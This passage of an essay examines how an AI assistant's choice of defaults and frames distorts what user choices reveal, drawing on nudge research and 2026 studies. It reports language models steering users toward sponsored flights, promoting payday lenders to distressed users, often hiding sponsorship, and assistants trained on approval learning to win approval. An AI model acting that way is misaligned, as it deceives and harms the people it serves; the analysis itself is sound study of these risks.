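Out of every 1,000 customers, 525 always take oranges, 175 always take apples, and 300 take whichever fruit is in front. If choices under the neutral display reveal what people prefer, 600 prefer oranges. These include the 525 who always take them, so only 75 of the 300 who follow the display (25%) prefer oranges. The other 225 prefer apples, so the shop should put apples in front, although all three simpler approaches favour oranges.

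The answer depends heavily on whether the neutral display really reveals what customers prefer. If 70% of all customers actually preferred oranges, though only 60% asked for them, then 58% of frame-dependent customers would prefer oranges. The shop should then put the oranges in front.

### Extrapolating from similar people

Sometimes no revelatory frame is available. Goldin and Reck's other method is to estimate what frame-dependent people prefer from consistent choosers who resemble them. Here is an invented example with 100 insurance customers, who see the two possible defaults at random:

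| Customers | Consistent | Consistent and prefer Gold | Frame-dependent | Frame-dependent, estimated to prefer Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 40 | 10 (25%) | 8 | 2 |
| New | 20 | 15 (75%) | 32 | 24 |
| All | 60 | 25 (42%) | 40 | 26 (65%) |

Adding up the opt-outs under the two defaults gives the number of consistent choosers in each row. Most consistent choosers prefer Bronze, so the rule of fewest opt-outs would make Bronze the default. But most people who follow the default are new customers, and new customers who choose consistently tend to prefer Gold, so the extrapolation favours Gold.

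The method assumes that among otherwise similar customers, following the default is unrelated to which plan they prefer. This could easily be false. New customers who keep the default may have less savings than those who reject it, and so have more reason to fear a large bill. An assistant that knows a lot about its users can compare people who are more alike, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

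### When the assistant has shaped the data

All these methods treat people's choices as given. But an assistant that has been advising those people for a year has already influenced their choices, even if it meant well.

In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 users always take Gold, 30 always take Bronze, and 40 take whichever plan is the default. Each plan is better for half of the 40. The rule of fewest opt-outs gives a tie, because 30 people opt out under either default. Suppose the assistant sincerely believes Gold is safer and tells everyone so for a year. As a result, 25 of the 40 now take Gold regardless of the default, but this hasn't changed which plan is better for anyone.

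Every rule now selects Gold. Only 30 people reject a Gold default, while 55 reject a Bronze one, and a majority takes Gold under both defaults. The 25 people whom the assistant persuaded now look like consistent choosers, but only because the assistant gave them the same advice under both defaults. Including them raises the share of apparently consistent choosers who take Gold from 50% to 65% (55 of 85).

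A page with no option ticked in advance doesn't undo the effect of a year of advice either. At least 55 people would choose Gold on it, and an analyst who thought the page revealed people's true preferences would treat them all as preferring Gold. Loewenstein and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in their experiment with medical directives, where people who chose again on a blank form still leaned towards their earlier default.

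Extrapolation can spread the assistant's influence. If the assistant persuaded mostly new customers, the analyst will conclude that new customers prefer Gold and apply this to the 15 people who still choose whichever option is ticked, even though Bronze could be better for all 15. The assistant would then be treating the effects of its own earlier advice as evidence that the advice was right.

### The spread of errors

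Choosing the right default for most people isn't always enough, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that a nudge's effect on welfare depends on how it changes both the average error people make and how much their errors vary.

They give the example of a health warning on sugary drinks. Some people drink too much because they don't think about their health. Others think about it a lot and already drink the amount that is best for them. The warning may have no effect on the inattentive people and may scare the careful ones into drinking less than they would like. Average consumption would then fall, as the policymaker wanted, but nobody would be better off.

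The same thing could happen in insurance. Suppose half of an assistant's users undervalue Gold by $40 a month, and the other half value it correctly. The assistant adds a vivid warning about hospital bills. The first half ignore it, and the second half now overvalue Gold by $20. As a rough rule, the harm grows with the square of the error, because a larger error leads more people to the wrong plan and costs each of them more. It therefore equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures the spread:

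| | Errors | Average | Average squared | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | −40 and 0 | −20 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| After the warning | −40 and +20 | −10 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The average error has halved, but the total harm has risen by a quarter. Allcott and colleagues prove that only the spread of the errors matters, not their average, if a well-chosen tax already corrects the average or if supply is fixed so that the nudge can't change how much people buy in total.

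To apply this, the researchers had to measure each person's error without asking whether she approved of the label. In their car experiment, participants stated how much more or less they would pay to lease a car that does 23 miles per gallon than one that does 30. The researchers had already calculated the correct difference for each participant from her answers to an earlier survey. Her error was the gap between her figure and theirs, and they paid participants more for coming closer. Most participants then answered again with a fuel-economy label in view. A control group answered again without one, which showed how much people's figures vary at random.

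Researchers cannot calculate the correct choice of sugary drink, so Allcott and colleagues estimated people's errors from survey measures of their nutrition knowledge and self-control. The choices were more realistic than in the car experiment, because about a fifth of participants received a drink they had chosen. But the researchers acknowledge that the estimates rest on strong assumptions. For example, people who report poor self-control may also like cola more, and the estimates could count some of that preference as error.

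All the labels reduced demand for the less efficient car or the sugary drink, but they also increased how much people's errors varied. The drink labels had a larger effect on people who made smaller errors. The estimates suggest that without a tax, the drink labels slightly increased total welfare and the car labels slightly reduced it, while with an ideal tax both reduced it. Graphic warnings changed demand more than enlarged nutrition labels did, but were worse for welfare overall. People also disliked looking at the graphic warnings and, according to Sunstein, would pay about $1 on average to avoid it. The exact figures probably don't apply outside these experiments, but they show how a nudge can move average choices in the intended direction and still reduce welfare.

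This supports Sunstein's case for personal advice, since a choice engine could limit its warning to people who undervalue Gold, though it would first have to identify them.

### Standards from outside

The researchers in the car experiment could measure errors because they fixed the right answer before showing anyone a label. An assistant also needs a standard of error that doesn't come from the choices it influences. User approval can't be that standard, because an assistant trained on approval learns to get more of it. If an assistant were already known to be reliable, its tick would be good evidence, but someone would have needed a standard to establish its reliability.

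There are at least three candidates, and each involves a value judgment.

| Source | What counts as an error | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | A choice that doesn't fit what she said she wanted | Her stated aims matter more than what she wants when she chooses |
| Informed choosers | A choice that well-informed people in her position wouldn't make | They want the same things as she does |
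| Measured outcomes | A choice that leads to higher costs or worse health | These outcomes matter, and someone has the right to weigh them against each other |

Judging a frame by measured outcomes requires a decision about how much the future matters, even though outcomes look like the most objective test. Sunstein assumes that a rational person adds up her well-being over her whole life, with a reasonable discount for later years. He acknowledges that this isn't straightforward if we think of a person as a series of selves. On that view, a buyer who ignores next year's fuel bills may not be making a mistake about her own interests.

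The three standards can disagree even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose the woman has a 60% chance of $500 in medical bills next year and a 40% chance of $4,000. Bronze would cost her $5,500 on average and Gold $6,100, so an assistant that goes by average cost will tick Bronze. But she has only $2,000 in savings and has said she never wants a medical bill she can't pay, so an assistant that goes by her stated goal will tick Gold. An assistant that goes by what informed choosers pick will tick Bronze if most insurance professionals of her age and health choose it, though those professionals may have much more in savings than she does.

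## What would make endorsement informative again?

A user's endorsement becomes better evidence of her welfare when the assistant stops choosing frames to get a particular answer, or when she becomes harder to sway. Several arrangements could do this, and some would take little effort. People who go along with any frame would still be the hardest to learn about.

### Frames assigned at random

In the example of 100 insurance users, suppose the company sets each user's default by a coin toss and records the result. Gold is chosen by 70% of users with a Gold default and 30% of those with a Bronze default. Because the defaults are assigned independently of what users are like, Goldin and Reck's method applies again. If nobody chooses a plan only when it isn't the default, 30% of users are consistent Gold choosers, 30% are consistent Bronze choosers and 40% are frame-dependent.

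The coin toss also prevents the assistant from targeting people who would accept anything. When the assistant preselected Gold only for those people, acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1. With random defaults, the ratio is 2.5 again, and an outsider with the records can check it.

Without the assumption that nobody picks against defaults, there may be no consistent choosers at all. Goldin and Reck point out that this is possible when the two percentages add up to 100, as 70 and 30 do. The figures would be the same if 70% of users followed the default and 30% chose against it.

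Even if the assumption holds, the shares don't show which plan is better for the 40 people in 100 who follow the default. Goldin and Reck suggest learning about some of them by making people less sensitive to the frame without changing which option they prefer, for example by reducing time pressure. Suppose the company gives a random half of its users a week to decide instead of ten minutes, and in that half Gold's share is 68% under one default and 38% under the other. Then 38% are consistent Gold choosers, 32% are consistent Bronze choosers and 30% follow the default. The extra time made 10 more people in 100 consistent, and 8 of those 10 chose Gold. The 30 who still follow the default may have different preferences from those 10, and the inference fails if the assistant used the week to persuade people to choose Gold.

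Tracking outcomes could help with the rest. The two default groups differ only in which plan the 40 received. If 8% of users with a Bronze default later have unpaid medical bills, compared with 6% of those with a Gold default, the whole difference comes from the 40, and Gold reduced the share of them with unpaid bills by 5 percentage points. This is an average, and someone has to decide that unpaid bills are the outcome that matters.

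Randomising the frame doesn't make users worse off on average if the assistant has no idea which plan suits whom. If it can match frame-dependent users to the better plan 90% of the time, randomising would put more of them in the worse plan, so the company might do it for only a tenth of its users. With 10,000 users, about 160 more people would end up in the worse plan, and the company could estimate the frame-dependent share to within about six percentage points.

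The experiment covers only the frames the company varies. Goldin cites field experiments by Levav and colleagues in which the effect of a default depended on the order of the options. Two versions each of the default, the order, the wording and the opening question make 16 combinations, and a conversation allows far more.

### Asking the same person twice

The coin toss shows how many users are consistent but not which ones. To find out, the assistant could ask each user twice, once under each default. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) went further by showing 596 Cornell students where their answers to hypothetical questions about retirement investments contradicted each other, then letting them reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted almost all the standard rules of consistent choice better than the old ones.

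Benjamin and colleagues think people's reconsidered answers are a better guide to their preferences than their first answers, which may contain mistakes. That is plausible when a student notices a mistake. But someone who learns that two of her answers conflict can also resolve the conflict by choosing one arbitrarily.

Memory causes another problem. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see the frames can affect what they choose. Suppose all 100 insurance users see Gold ticked first and Bronze ticked a week later, and half of the 40 frame-dependent users remember their first answer and repeat it. Then 50 people take Gold both times, and Gold is better for 40 of them (80%). The figure was 71% after a single acceptance, and would be 100% after two if no one were influenced by memory. A longer gap gives people time to forget, but their health or income may also change.

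How many people seem inconsistent also depends on how the questions are presented. *Risk aversion and framing effects* gave people ten choices between lotteries. Contradictory answers were significantly more common when the choices came one at a time than when they came together. They were also more common when the probabilities of winning rose or came in random order than when they fell. Experience and real incentives greatly reduced them. Fatigue probably has the opposite effect, since a bored user who accepts whichever option is preselected will seem to be swayed by the frame even if she has firm preferences, so asking twice makes more sense for a health plan than for a film.

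### Choosing without a default

The assistant could also leave every option unticked and require the user to choose. After a European ruling, Google added a screen to new Android devices that required users to pick a search engine. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in an experiment that, according to ProMarket, involved 2,354 American desktop users. Requiring Google users to make an active choice barely increased the market share of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An earlier version of the paper reported an increase of 1.1 percentage points.

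Some users seem to have stayed with Google because they underestimated Bing, and a choice screen doesn't correct that mistake. When the researchers paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to continue with it, though people who take such an offer may not be typical. Kandula (2026) notes in *Competition by Design* that there is little evidence on whether choice screens make consumers better off.

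A page without a default still lists something first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) randomised the order of options to measure the effect of position, and found that it affected people more than AI agents. If the 40 frame-dependent insurance users now take the first plan on the list instead of the ticked one, choosing that plan still has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If having to choose makes half of them work out which plan suits them, the ratio rises to 5. The company could find out which of these happened by randomising the order.

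### Formats that users ask for

Users can also set part of the frame themselves. The woman could tell her assistant to always show all plans in one table, with the premium, the deductible and the total cost in a cheap year and an expensive one.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind on twelve language models. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a website with sponsors and had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The researchers then added one request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

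| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost eliminated the effect of sponsorship, although one small model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. It also worked better than anything the researchers tried on the website's side. When they added an instruction to the website's prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%.

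The effect can't all be attributed to the comparison table, because the same request included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule was nearly as effective alone. The rule largely settles the choice between two similar flights, but not between Bronze and Gold, which depends on next year's bills. The study also had no human participants, so it shows that users can change what an assistant recommends, but not that they then choose better.

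Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, the researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans, to a user who described financial distress. The open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers argue that such a user is in no position to shop around, so only safety training can help. They didn't try the table request in this test. It might well help less, because even a neutral table would list only payday lenders.

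A fixed format can also make an assistant's own advice more consistent. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same probabilities expressed as gains or as losses, and the category of their recommendation changed in 32% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and no. Putting the probabilities into one standard form first reduced such changes from 34% to 7%.

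### Who frames the choice of frame?

One objection is that someone also frames the choice of format. If the assistant offers "a simple view or a detailed one", most people will probably choose the simple one, and the assistant then decides what to leave out. Every choice has some frame, so if the woman had to make an earlier, unframed choice to escape the assistant's influence, she could never escape it.

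But her choice of format can be influenced by framing, as long as the choice is outside the control of whoever wants to steer her later. Suppose a public exchange asks her in March whether she wants to see monthly or yearly prices. The wording will sway some people, but the exchange has no reason to sway them towards the plan an assistant will promote in November, so any errors in their answers won't systematically favour that plan. This protection disappears if the assistant's company wrote the form, or if the assistant can talk her into changing her instructions in October.

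The woman could also have her own AI agent deal with the insurer's assistant, but sellers can sway agents too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first option in 56% of 14,976 trials. When GPT-4o shopped for headphones, an appeal to authority influenced its choices about as much as a 20% difference in price.

The regress would end if the format left the assistant nothing to decide. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox formally define "transparent frames" for choices that involve risk or time, show that these frames are unique, and give procedures for constructing them. If everyone accepted the definition, an assistant would have no discretion over the layout. This should work best for lotteries, which have known probabilities, whereas nobody knows the woman's chance of a $4,000 medical bill. Someone would also still have to argue that this kind of transparency is the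 right standard.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Telling users about a frame does little to protect them, as Salvi and colleagues found with the labels in their book experiment. An assistant may also fail to tell them. In one of Maier and colleagues' tests, the user asked to book with a particular airline. GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials and clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those. These figures are rough, because another language model judged the replies and different judges often disagreed about concealment.

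Disclosure to an outsider is more useful. A regulator with a log of who saw which frame could detect that an assistant showed the Gold default only to people who accept any default. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) mentions a further safeguard, the publicity principle, which bars governments from policies they wouldn't be willing to defend in public. But a company could easily defend "we tick the plan we think is best for you", so it would also have to publish how it chooses its frames.

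A stronger measure is to bar whoever sets the frame from profiting from the choice, just as the human advisers are barred from taking money from insurers. This would make the tick better evidence of welfare. An assistant that earns a commission on Gold might tick it for all 40 frame-dependent users and be right for 20, while an assistant with no stake that judged correctly 70% of the time would be right for 28.

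Lowering commissions may not be enough. Maier and colleagues found that raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The instruction to favour sponsors stayed in place throughout, and the model's recommendations seem to have depended mainly on whether the user could afford the more expensive flight. The researchers also predict that comparison websites will limit what sponsors can charge, as they did for air fares, but a website that sells the top places in its rankings has the same conflict of interest.

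Separation doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Hertwig and Ryall show that for any harmful nudge a policymaker with different interests would choose, some cognitive bias would lead a well-meaning policymaker to choose it too. An assistant without commissions may also have other incentives, such as getting good ratings or subscription renewals from its users.

### A chance to reverse

Thaler and Sunstein see the right to opt out as a safeguard against confused or badly motivated policymakers. But opting out, like regret, is better evidence once the woman has seen some bills.

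Suppose Gold is the default for 100 users and 70 accept it, including 20 who would be better off with Bronze. Gold is then better for 50 of the 70 (71%). Six months later, someone asks those 70 whether they want to switch. If 10 of the 20 notice that Gold doesn't suit them and switch, Gold is better for 50 of the remaining 60 (83%). If only 2 do, it is better for 50 of the remaining 68 (74%), hardly more than at the start.

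The search-engine experiment suggests that few people notice unless someone prompts them. When the researchers changed Google users' default to Bing, many never switched back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to inattention. A question that requires an answer should therefore work better than a button in the settings. Who asks also matters, because the assistant could word the question as "Do you want to give up your protection against large bills?" An exchange could instead send everyone the same question, with the two answers in random order.

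Easy reversal is expensive in insurance. If people could move to Gold as soon as they fell ill, its insurer would collect low premiums from the healthy and pay the bills of the sick, and Gold would become much more expensive. Reversal periods work better for subscriptions and search engines, and they help little with surgery or adoption.

### Knowing when not to recommend

An assistant that can't tell whether its advice will help could stay silent. Uğurel and Yabe simulated this in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), using 250 artificial travellers who chose leisure outings over 60 days. Each outing's net benefit was its enjoyment minus the burden of getting there. One rule allowed a recommendation only if the outing was likely enough to have a net benefit of zero or more. Another allowed a recommendation only if the expected regret, the shortfall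 from the best available outing, was low enough.

| Policy | Average net benefit | Worse off than by own choice |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| At least 60% likely to benefit | 0.231 | 32.2% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% |

Under the two rules, the share of travellers who were worse off fell by about a fifth. The rules also closed about half the gap in average benefit between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge. They withheld 45% to 62% of recommendations, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender.

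A rule can also be too strict. If p is the probability that some recommendation passes the test, μ is the average benefit of those that pass, and U is the average benefit of the traveller's own choice, then average welfare is

pμ + (1 − p)U.

A stricter test can raise μ, but it lowers p. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under their assumptions, welfare peaks at a moderate level of strictness. In the simulation, a recommender that required 90% confidence never recommended anything.

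The artificial travellers gave feedback based on how much they had actually benefited. An assistant that has learned to win approval would get less accurate feedback, and might be most confident where it should abstain. Abstaining still helps an outside observer, because it leaves some choices that the assistant didn't prompt, which the observer can use for comparison.

### Why a frame-setter may prefer users who are easy to steer

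All these measures leave the user as easy to sway as before. Hertwig and Ryall call training that improves people's own judgment a boost. The assistant could teach the woman that Gold becomes cheaper once her bills pass $2,800, which would help her every year, whichever plan it preselected. If such training led 30 of the 40 frame-dependent users to choose consistently and well, the likelihood ratio for accepting a default would rise from 2.5 to 10. Some training seems to last. People who learn to restate probabilities as frequencies, such as 5% as 5 people in 100, tend to keep the skill.

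Hertwig and Ryall built a model of when a policymaker would provide a boost. A policymaker and a person with a cognitive bias face a long series of decisions. Each time, the policymaker can do nothing, nudge or boost. A boost is free and removes the bias for good, while a nudge leaves it in place. Their interests agree on one kind of decision and conflict on another. If nudges work on both kinds, the policymaker never boosts.

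A simplified version with made-up payoffs shows why. A company gains 1 whenever the woman chooses what it wants and loses 1 whenever she doesn't, and their interests agree nine years out of ten. If it keeps nudging her, it gains 1 every year. If it boosts her, it gains 1 in nine years and loses 1 in the tenth, an average of 0.8 a year. So it keeps nudging, even in the years when a boost would have served both just as well.

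The person can lose a lot from this. In Hertwig and Ryall's medical example, an elderly man has symptoms that mean cancer in 5% of cases and colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in the rest. He wants conventional treatment for cancer and natural remedies for colitis. A test identifies the disease correctly 90% of the time, so if he follows it, he gets the treatment he wants 90% of the time. With a boost, he would realise that even after a positive test for cancer, he has only a 32% chance of having it. He would then always choose natural remedies and get the treatment he wants 95% of the time. But the policymaker sincerely believes in conventional treatment for colitis and considers cancer treatment for the elderly poor value. It therefore nudges him towards the opposite of what the test suggests, and he gets the treatment he wants only 10% of the time.

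Two changes to the model make boosts more likely. First, if nudges don't work on the decisions where interests agree, an impatient policymaker may boost to get those right. Second, the person may be able to dismiss the policymaker. In a version with three periods and a bonus for a good record, the policymaker starts by nudging and boosts only if bad early results put a large enough bonus at risk. If the person is lucky early on, the policymaker keeps nudging him against his interests.

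The model is about governments and assumes perfect training and a bias that never fades by itself, but a company that profits from some of its users' choices has a similar incentive. Competition could weaken that incentive if users preferred assistants that taught them something, but teaching by schools or consumer groups would be safer. Maier and colleagues recommend this for the comparison-table request, which takes a minute to learn. The woman won't learn from such training how much she should mind a large bill.

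### Matching remedies to endorsements

| Remedy | Endorsement it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random, recorded frames | The choice, failure to opt out, satisfaction | Some people defy defaults, and untested frames may matter |
| Asking again under the opposing frame | The choice | People repeat the answer they remember |
| No default | Failure to opt out, which becomes a choice | People take the first option listed |
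| Standing instructions and fixed formats | Consent beforehand, the choice | The frame-setter influences the instructions or picks the options |
| Frame logs open to outsiders | Approval after disclosure | Nobody checks the logs |
| Separating frame-setter and beneficiary | Consent beforehand, failure to opt out | The frame-setter makes honest mistakes |
| Delayed, prompted reversal | Failure to opt out, satisfaction | People don't notice a bad match, or luck misleads them |
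| Abstaining when the benefit is unclear | The choice | The assistant is wrongly confident |
| Boosting | The choice, failure to opt out | Whoever could provide the training profits from withholding it |
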